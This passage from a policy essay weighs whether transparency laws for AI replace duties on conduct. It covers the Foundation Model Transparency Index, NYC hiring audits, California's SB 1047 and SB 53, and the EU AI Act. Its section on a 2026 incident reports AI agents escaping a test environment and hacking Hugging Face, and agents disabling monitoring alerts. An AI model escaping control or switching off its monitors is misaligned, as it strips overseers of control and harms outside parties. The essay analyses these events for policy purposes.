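The removal of the red lines meets only part of the first test. The expert group's early list of prohibitions disappeared during negotiations, but it was replaced by the language of "tensions" rather than by transparency. This is better evidence that ethics guidelines can weaken proposed limits than that transparency in particular does so. Drafts of California's recent AI bills offer a more direct test.

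American privacy law comes closer to replacing obligations with transparency. Under its traditional approach of "notice and consent", as Zalnieriute describes it, a company avoids liability as long as its privacy policy states how it uses people's data. Few people read these policies, and a customer who objects may have no alternative service. Disclosure therefore takes the place of a limit on the use of data, and a transparency rule can protect the practice that the company discloses. The approach has never covered all data, since special laws restrict the use of medical records, for example.

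Experiments can test the effect on public opinion. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) did this for environmental policy in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary programmes in which companies limited their own environmental harm. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry took part. Those programmes involved some change in conduct, so a promise of openness alone might have a smaller effect. A researcher could test this by showing an AI company's transparency principles to one group but not another, then asking both whether the government should require safety tests before a model's release.

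## Whether companies and governments disclose what they promise

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the most detailed record of what AI developers publish. Academic researchers have issued it three times since October 2023. It covers companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies met an average of 41 of the 100 criteria. IBM met 95, while xAI and Midjourney met 14 each.

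The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply. Most of the fall comes from changes in which companies the researchers scored, and they also changed most of the questions, so it is not good evidence that companies became much less open.

### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions about whether a company has disclosed something specific. Each "yes" earns one point. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company deals with the consequences.

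All 13 companies met the indicator on terms of use. It is easy to meet because companies have their own reasons to publish their terms, which can help them defend themselves in court. Nine met a slightly harder indicator by naming who provided the computers that trained the model.

No company met the indicator on train-test overlap, which requires a developer to measure and disclose how much of its test material was also in the training data. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Without the overlap figure, a customer comparing two models' published results cannot tell how much of the difference comes from memorised answers.

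A company does not always earn a point for answering a question. When asked how it acquired the data for its o3 model, OpenAI listed public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users and human trainers. This answer scored 0, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

In 2025, the researchers asked 23 companies to report on all 100 indicators, and seven did. The researchers wrote reports for six others from public information, with an AI agent helping them search. The other ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined or did not reply, and one company said its team was too busy.

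Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases. They settled the rest by discussion and sent every company its provisional scores. Each company then clarified or corrected an average of 19 disclosures, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. A company's score therefore partly reflects how much effort it put into responding.

The Stanford University centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues state that the partnerships did not influence the scores, and they published each company's answers so others can check.

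| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

A dash means the researchers did not score the company that year. The averages for 2023 and 2024 also include companies that are no longer in the index.

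### What companies keep to themselves

Companies disclosed least about their training data, meeting only 15% of the indicators on its basic properties, such as size and languages. They met 25% of the indicators on how much people use the models and for what, 26% of those on computing power, 29% of those on impact, and 69% of those on acceptable use policies, which tell customers what they may not do.

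Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, since a list of sources could help the people suing them. Companies may also want to hide their computing power because it is a competitive advantage. Google told the researchers that exact figures, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 indicators to protect its "competitive advantages and intellectual property".

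Some companies disclose the same information despite these plausible reasons for withholding it. IBM met all 34 indicators on how it built its model. It estimated that one model cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. IBM may have less to lose than its rivals because it sells mainly to businesses, which want to know what risks they take on with a model. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. The developers thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about their use of it.

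Companies are also more willing to publish good news than bad. When they released their models, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what the models could do, but only four published tests of the risks. A strong result on a mathematics test helps sell a model, whereas a published risk could help someone who later sues the company over it.

It is harder to learn what happens after a model is released. No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its main model, and ten disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. Meta was the only large American technology company other than IBM to disclose any. It estimated that training emitted 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gases. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* reviewed how 13 organisations document the effects of their models and also found uneven progress. It warns that new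 commitments and laws increasingly direct such information to private recipients instead of the public.

### Did transparency decline?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the 2025 results. The average score had fallen 17 points in a year, but only nine companies appear in both editions. Their average fell from 55 to 49, which accounts for about a third of the drop. The rest came from replacing five companies that had averaged about 63 in 2024 with four that averaged 21.5 in 2025.

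All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. This probably lowered their scores, because a company can reveal facts in its own report that an outsider might not find. The other seven companies averaged 56 in 2024 and 54 in 2025. Five of them scored lower, but large gains by IBM and Writer nearly offset those declines.

A similar effect exaggerated the earlier rise from 37 to 58. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to report. Companies then released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise.

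The indicators were the same in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 the researchers kept only nine unchanged. They wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from old ones. Many became stricter. A company could previously earn a point with a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Other requirements became easier to meet. For example, companies now have to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data instead of all of them.

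No calculation from the total scores can separate stricter marking from greater secrecy. A company that disclosed exactly as much as before could have lost points, and IBM's gain of 31 is more impressive than it looks. Better evidence comes from comparing what a company wrote about the same subject in both years. Wan and colleagues give several examples:

- AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 2024 and disclosed no figure in 2025. It also stopped disclosing the energy and computing power it used for training.
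- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and nobody in 2025.
- Meta disclosed the type of chip it used in both years, but the number of chips only in 2024. It also released no technical report for its Llama 4 model.
- Mistral's main model in 2024 had open weights, which anyone could download. Its main model in 2025 did not.

These are real reductions in disclosure, but they are selected examples, and the paper does not count how many such losses and gains occurred among the nine unchanged indicators. The companies were also describing different models each year. Mistral, for instance, did not withdraw its old model when it kept the new one closed.

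Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, come closer to isolating the trend by applying the same criteria to older and newer models. They scored 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 of the 2025 indicators, all about a model's initial training. In the 24 cases where they could compare a release with its predecessor, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Overall, later releases lost 38 points and gained 28.

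The study's scores suggest a moderate decline in disclosure. The first Llama model met 10 of the 24 criteria, Llama 2 met 6 and Llama 3.1 met 8. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases. But the study covers only models whose weights are public, so it provides no evidence about OpenAI's or Anthropic's main products. An AI model did the first round of scoring, and although both researchers checked its work, neither scored the releases independently.

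A total score can also stay the same while the disclosures behind it change. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two releases from one family of open models, both scored 17. OLMo 3 gained three points, including one for describing the chips used in training, and lost three others, including one for disclosing the amount of computing power.

The evidence shows that several prominent developers disclose less about how they build their models than they used to, but it does not establish that the industry became 17 points less transparent in a year.

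### Are the disclosures true and useful?

The index measures whether a company has made a statement. Its scorers cannot inspect the company's data centres or training files to check the statement, so a false figure for energy use would earn the same point as an accurate one.

Accurate documents can also go out of date, because companies often retrain a model or adjust its safety filters after release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models over the internet. Seven published numerical results from safety tests, but none published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the company was serving the same model it had tested.

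DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind that name several times. It publicly recorded at least one of these changes, but a bank that had chosen the model based on its test results would need to notice the change and find out whether the results still applied. Independent testing could help, but the terms of service of six of the nine companies restrict or may discourage it.

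A company also earns as much credit for publishing its terms of use as for disclosing its model's training data, although the training data is much harder to find out about in any other way. It can even earn a point for admitting that it lacks some information, such as the energy its cloud provider used, if it names the provider. A regulator then knows whom to ask, but the public still does not have the figure.

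A company may also learn to write for the scorers. The researchers gave companies sample answers in 2025, and almost all of IBM's disclosures followed their format, which makes them easier to compare with other companies' disclosures. Part of IBM's lead may therefore come from skill and effort in filling in the form, though a company without the facts could not have scored 95 by copying the format.

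Transparency scores for the industry can vary greatly with the questions asked. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, includes 21 questions based on the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. The 39 models it covers earned an average of 64% of the available points. Two small Llama models from Meta earned 74%, while Meta earned 31% in the index for the larger Llama 4. These scores don't directly contradict each other because the models differ, but calling a company "transparent" means little without the list of questions.

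### Company promises beside company scores

The index's indicators come from researchers, not from the companies' principles, so it does not test whether companies keep their promises. Comparing the indicators with the principles shows that some of the promises require little of the companies.

IBM's principles are unusually specific in requiring companies to be clear about who trains their AI systems and what data they use. IBM's score of 95 fits this promise, and according to Stanford HAI it was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the data. We can't conclude from one company that specific promises cause disclosure, since a company that already intended to be open would find such a promise easier to make.

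Meta lists "transparency and control" among its principles for responsible AI, but explains it mainly as giving people more say over how its products use their data. It could keep that promise even though it scored 31 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index and published no technical report on Llama 4.

OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, so its score of 35 is consistent with what it announced. It also said that sharing safety research would become more important, and the scores partly support this. OpenAI met 60% of the indicators on risks, well above the average of 32%, but only 8% of those on how it acquired its data.

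Google scored 41 and earned no points for basic information about its model, such as its size and design. Its current AI principles do not promise the public this information. Google had separately committed publicly to releasing documents about its new models, but it was late in releasing them for Gemini 2.5. Stanford HAI reports that British lawmakers questioned the delay in light of those commitments. They could do so because Google had promised a particular document, so anyone could see that it was missing.

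### The British government's register of algorithms

The same test applies to governments that promise to describe their own systems. The UK published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. It is a form on which a public body states what an algorithmic tool does, why the body uses it, who is responsible for it, what data it uses, how staff oversee it and what risks it poses. The government publishes the completed forms, called records, on its website.

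The standard was voluntary at first, but in February 2024 the government announced that it would become mandatory for central government departments. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, with exemptions for matters such as national security. The requirement is government policy rather than an Act of Parliament, so a department that ignores it does not break a law.

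In November 2024, three years after the launch, the Guardian reported that the register contained only nine records and that no department had added one since the February announcement. None of the records described the machine learning that the Department for Work and Pensions was using to look for fraud in benefit claims, although an error could delay money a claimant needed for food or rent.

The government published a batch of new records the following month. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records by January 2025 and warned in its report *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that slow progress was putting public trust at risk. In 2023, the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, surveyed 87 government bodies and found that 32 were already using AI. Some of their tools probably fell outside the standard, so a compliance rate can't be calculated from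 these two figures.

Calculating that rate would require a full list of the tools that departments use, which the register does not provide. The researchers behind the index publish a zero for anything a company withholds from them, but the register has no entry for a tool that a department does not report. A person whose benefit claim was flagged by such a tool may never learn that a record is missing.

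## What happened when transparency was written into law

New York City went further than the British government by legally requiring employers to make similar disclosures, with fines for those that don't. California, New York State, Illinois and the European Union have since passed broader laws. Their records help show whether enforceable transparency supports duties on conduct or replaces them.

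### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use software to score or rank people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool and the characteristics it will assess.

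The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 20% of women, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.5. The employer has to publish that figure, but Local Law 144 does not require it to stop using the tool. Other laws forbid discrimination in hiring, and a rejected applicant could use the figure as evidence in a claim under them. Publication could therefore support existing rules on conduct, as the yearly reports on drinking water did. The risk of such claims also gives an employer with bad results a reason not to publish them.

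Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule them. Employers judge this for themselves and don't have to publish their reasoning. An employer whose managers glance at the scores before deciding may conclude that the law does not apply. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer has no tool, has an exempt tool or is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

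The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts separately. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe $44,000. But the city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and applicants who never received a notice had little basis for making one.

In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department in charge had received two complaints in about two years. Three quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's auditors made to the city's helpline were misdirected. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

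This record is stronger evidence against lightly enforced disclosure laws than against disclosure laws in general. One gap would be easy to close by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool. An inspector could then at least compare the declarations with the published audits.

### California's two bills on frontier models

California offers a closer test of whether transparency replaces conduct duties, because its legislature passed two bills on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

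The comparison below uses the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and the text of the later law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one that meets a standard of reasonable care | Write, follow and publish one that covers ten topics |
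| General care | Take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm | No general duty |
| Release | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a report on the model by the time of release |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down before training starts | No duty |
| Security | Put reasonable protections in place before training | Describe how the company protects unreleased models from theft or tampering |
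| Outside audit | Every year, with a published report | Describe any use of outside assessors |
| Use inside the company | No use beyond training and testing if the risk is unreasonable | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Protected whistleblowers | All employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who assess or manage the risks | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents |
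| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 was also a transparency bill, since it would have required developers to publish redacted versions of their safety plans and audit reports. SB 53 kept the published plan and added a report for each new model, which states the model's intended uses and, for the largest companies, summarises the risk assessments. SB 53 dropped the duties that limited what a developer could do, so no official can forbid a release under it because the model is too dangerous.

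The legislators wrote in SB 53 that they intended to create transparency, but they also acknowledged that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", though they did not require such care.

Only one duty governing developers' conduct survived in SB 53. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. If a company promises in its framework to monitor its AI agents continuously during tests and then leaves some tests unmonitored, it breaks the law even if nothing goes wrong. This makes published promises enforceable, which hardly any AI principles document does.

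SB 53 lets the company decide what to promise in its framework. The company must describe its "approach" to subjects such as testing, security and outside assessment, but the law sets no minimum for any of them. A framework that promised only "appropriate monitoring" would be much harder to violate than one with specific commitments. The company can also weaken its framework later, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 1047 would have required a plan specific enough for an outsider to check and strict enough to satisfy the bill's duty of care.

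Under both bills, the state's Attorney General seeks penalties in court. For a model that used $100 million of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Those fines applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but a court could also have ordered a developer to change its conduct. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but face no penalty under SB 53's penalty clause.

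SB 53 also sends much of the information to officials rather than the public. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy and security allow.

### Why the conduct duties disappeared

SB 1047 passed both chambers with strong majorities. The bill's opponents included several technology companies, the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill*. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business association, argued that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and endangered the state's position as the industry's centre. It asked for future laws with clear and consistent definitions (CalChamber,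 2024).

Governor Newsom of California gave different reasons in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that safety rules had to be enforceable. But he objected that the bill imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without enough evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

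Newsom's objection about basic functions has some force, since under the earlier bill a developer might have had to take the same precautions for a model that drafts emails as for one that controls machinery. But his point about evidence explains his two decisions better. SB 53 also selects models by size, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and applies whatever people use the model for. The bills differ mainly in the burden they place on developers. Requiring companies to publish risk assessments is a reasonable way to collect evidence before setting limits.

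Senator Scott Wiener replied that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He said the veto left companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener added the report's main ideas to SB 53, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, all advocacy groups, sponsored the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047 and were still interested in conduct duties, but they backed the bill that could pass.

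Technology companies also lobbied on the weaker bill, SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after this pressure. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), adds that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects. A software engineer who discovers a danger but is not responsible for managing risk may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

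Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI fully fits the theory that companies used transparency to fend off stricter rules. Such companies should have opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53, the disclosure law. Anthropic comes closest, having asked for changes to SB 1047, but it wrote in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 outright the next year. OpenAI opposed both bills, so it can't have been offering the state disclosure in exchange for fewer limits on its conduct, although it may have hoped for lighter federal rules.

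The two bills therefore only partly support the argument that transparency replaces obligations. Legislators passed duties on how developers must act in SB 1047, and SB 53, the law that took effect, contains few of them. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047 months before anyone introduced SB 53, so he did not trade one for the other. After the veto, the realistic alternative to a transparency law was probably no law. SB 53 could still have done harm later if it had persuaded people that the problem was solved, a possibility that events in 2026 tested.

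### The incident that fell below the threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

SB 53 had been in force for almost seven months and requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state said this event did not qualify, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The definition covers four kinds of event:

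- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

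A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

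The agents escaped control and carried out a cyberattack, but nobody is known to have been hurt, and nothing suggests losses near $1 billion. A developer doesn't have to report losing control of a model, even completely, if the model injures nobody.

Only the rule on deception can apply before anyone suffers harm. It is narrow, because an agent that finds a way out of a test environment has not necessarily deceived anyone. Later, in October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This seems closer to the definition, but the state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

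Pho reports that Wiener called the narrower law a mistake and said Newsom should have accepted the original bill. On incident reporting, the texts support him. SB 1047 defined an incident as an event that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, including through a model acting on its own in ways no user requested or a critical failure of technical controls. OpenAI would probably have had to inform the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning about the attack, assuming the models were large and expensive enough for the bill to cover them.

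It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its ban on dangerous models exempted training and reasonable testing, which is what OpenAI was doing. Other duties would have applied from the start of training, including being able to shut a model down and taking reasonable care to prevent critical harm. But critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain attacks or crimes, or comparably grave harm. A court might therefore have found that the tests posed no unreasonable risk of harm on that scale.

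OpenAI published an account of the incident although no law required it to. A legal duty would have set a deadline and applied even to companies that preferred to stay silent. It might also have given officials more detail than OpenAI chose to publish.

### How California responded

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it was the first major AI developer to request changes to the law. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development. OpenAI had once opposed SB 53, a disclosure law, but now wanted it to cover developers' conduct as well.

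But OpenAI's proposed definition of an incident was narrow. It covered conduct that could bypass another party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. The definition fits the Hugging Face attack, but it might exclude an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring without affecting anyone else's systems.

Newsom returned to some of the ideas he had vetoed. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He asked how the state could require outside safety evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of their published frameworks and a "kill switch" for emergencies. He also wanted companies to report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model. The order itself imposed none of these duties on developers.

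At the end of September, the Governor of California signed a group of AI laws that restrict conduct. The Governor's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a ban on dismissing or disciplining workers based on AI alone, and a requirement that developers of clinical decision tools take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias. Other measures require disclosure, for example when an AI system has caused a mass layoff.

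California adopted conduct duties within a year of SB 53, its transparency law for frontier models, which is evidence against the idea that disclosure laws reduce the political will to regulate further. The evidence is limited because the measures Newsom announced mostly concern employers, health care and impersonation. The frontier developers that SB 53 covers did not face comparable limits, and the question of imposing them reopened only after a cyberattack.

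### The state's case against OpenAI

In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident. He subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither written for AI. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, California's unfair competition law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code, a 19th-century provision, allows public authorities to act against a public nuisance, traditionally something like a polluting factory that endangers a whole community.

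SB 53 is not on that page. It could still matter to the case, because the unfair competition law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and if those policies were part of its published framework, SB 53 required the company to follow them. But the older laws offer remedies SB 53 does not. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he calls risky, whereas the penalty clause in SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

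Part of his case depends on what OpenAI told the public. Bonta alleges that the company repeatedly described its test environments as secure and closely monitored, while using a flawed one to test models it knew were dangerous. If he proves this, OpenAI's own statements will help make it liable. Voluntary disclosure can help a state enforce a conduct duty, because the state can compare what a company said with what it did.

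The complaint also illustrates how much a company can hold back after announcing an incident. According to Bonta, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He says it refused to give detailed information about all of them and answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

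OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told Boone that the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General's office.

If the state wins, the result will be better evidence about general law than about transparency law. Nuisance and unfair competition law is flexible enough to cover a new kind of harm, but a company cannot easily tell in advance what it requires. A duty such as "monitor every test of a model with advanced hacking abilities" would be clearer for both sides.

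### The European Union's combination of duties

The EU's AI Act combines the two kinds of duty. It bans some practices, sets safety requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and requires information at several points. Its parts take effect at different times, and an amendment adopted in 2026 postponed many of them.

| Part of the AI Act | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | No social scoring, no harmful manipulation and other bans | 2 February 2025 |
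| Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models document them and publish a summary of their training content | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful models test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| Articles 9–15, for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and clear instructions | 2 December 2027 |
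| Articles 9–15, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | The same | 2 August 2028 |

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 53 requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, the subject they disclose least about. But the summary does not have to list every source, and the fuller documentation goes to the authorities and to companies that build products on the model.

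For the most powerful models, Article 55 goes beyond SB 53 by requiring developers to reduce serious risks, not only describe how they approach them. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Several duties in the EU AI Act would help Dana, whose bank refused her a loan because of an automated score. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The company that built the scoring model would have to examine its data for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination. This duty is relevant here because the model deducts points from part-time workers. Article 13 would require the company to give the bank instructions that explain the model's accuracy and limitations. The bank would have to tell Dana that it was using the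 system. Under Article 86, she could ask the bank for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

These duties support one another. The duty to examine data for bias applies even if Dana never complains. The instructions help the bank supervise a model it did not build. A regulator who receives a complaint can ask for the technical records.

But most of this has not taken effect yet. The rules for listed uses were due in August 2026, and the amendment delayed them to December 2027 because the technical standards companies need were not ready. Article 86 kept its original date, but it covers only decisions based on listed high-risk systems, so its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain. Until then Dana would rely mainly on the GDPR, under which the Court of Justice has required a usable explanation of an automated credit decision.

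The delay postponed both conduct duties and some transparency duties, including the instructions required by Article 13. But the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot took effect on time, unlike the duty to build a fairer credit model. Simpler duties are easier to start enforcing, so a legislature that wants both notices and safety requirements may have the notices years earlier.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

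Other American states have mostly followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's history resembles California's. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to replace much of its text, including the ban, with language close to SB 53's. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

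New York's case is stronger evidence of substitution than California's, because the same bill lost its release ban and kept its disclosure duties in one negotiation. It does not prove that Hochul would have signed the ban without the option of a transparency law. She might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom did in California.

The proposals in Congress go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three of them, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

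The proposals differ in how the government would use that power. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could block a model without Congress first defining what a safe model must do. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against others. That liability rule would matter to a company in Hugging Face's position.

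Requiring approval shifts the burden of missing information from officials to the company. Under a disclosure law, officials have to find the problem in what the company publishes and then persuade someone to act. If the company needs permission, it has a reason to supply the evidence. Requiring approval can delay useful products, though, and it works only if the regulator has staff who can judge the evidence.

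### The case for disclosure with verification

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, makes the best-developed case for laws like SB 53. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but that waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. A disclosure law, the report argues, produces evidence in the meantime. Companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and publish the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims.

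The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as a first step that should not be the last. On this view, transparency is an early stage of regulation, not an alternative to it. Events in California fit that description fairly well, since officials are now considering how to verify frameworks that companies publish only because the law requires them to.

However, SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. It requires no outside audit and gives no agency explicit power to inspect a model or enter a laboratory. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries that the companies write. The Attorney General can sue a company for making a false statement or failing to follow its framework, but first has to learn that the statement is false. In the Hugging Face case, the state subpoenaed the missing details and says the company withheld most of them.

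Ziosi and the other contributors recognise part of this problem. They say California needs a stronger system for evaluating AI and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. One of the writers has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the law. These moves give readers a reason to check the argument, though they also mean that some contributors know the institutions well.

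Verification could leave companies free to choose their methods. The state could require an outside evaluator to confirm each year that a developer had followed its published framework, as contemplated in Newsom's order. It could also lower the reporting threshold to cover any loss of control that affects another organisation's systems. A company would then have to report such an event before anyone established whether it could have caused a catastrophe.

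The existing threshold also limits what the public will learn. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. Because the state decided that the Hugging Face attack was not such an incident, the first report may leave it out.
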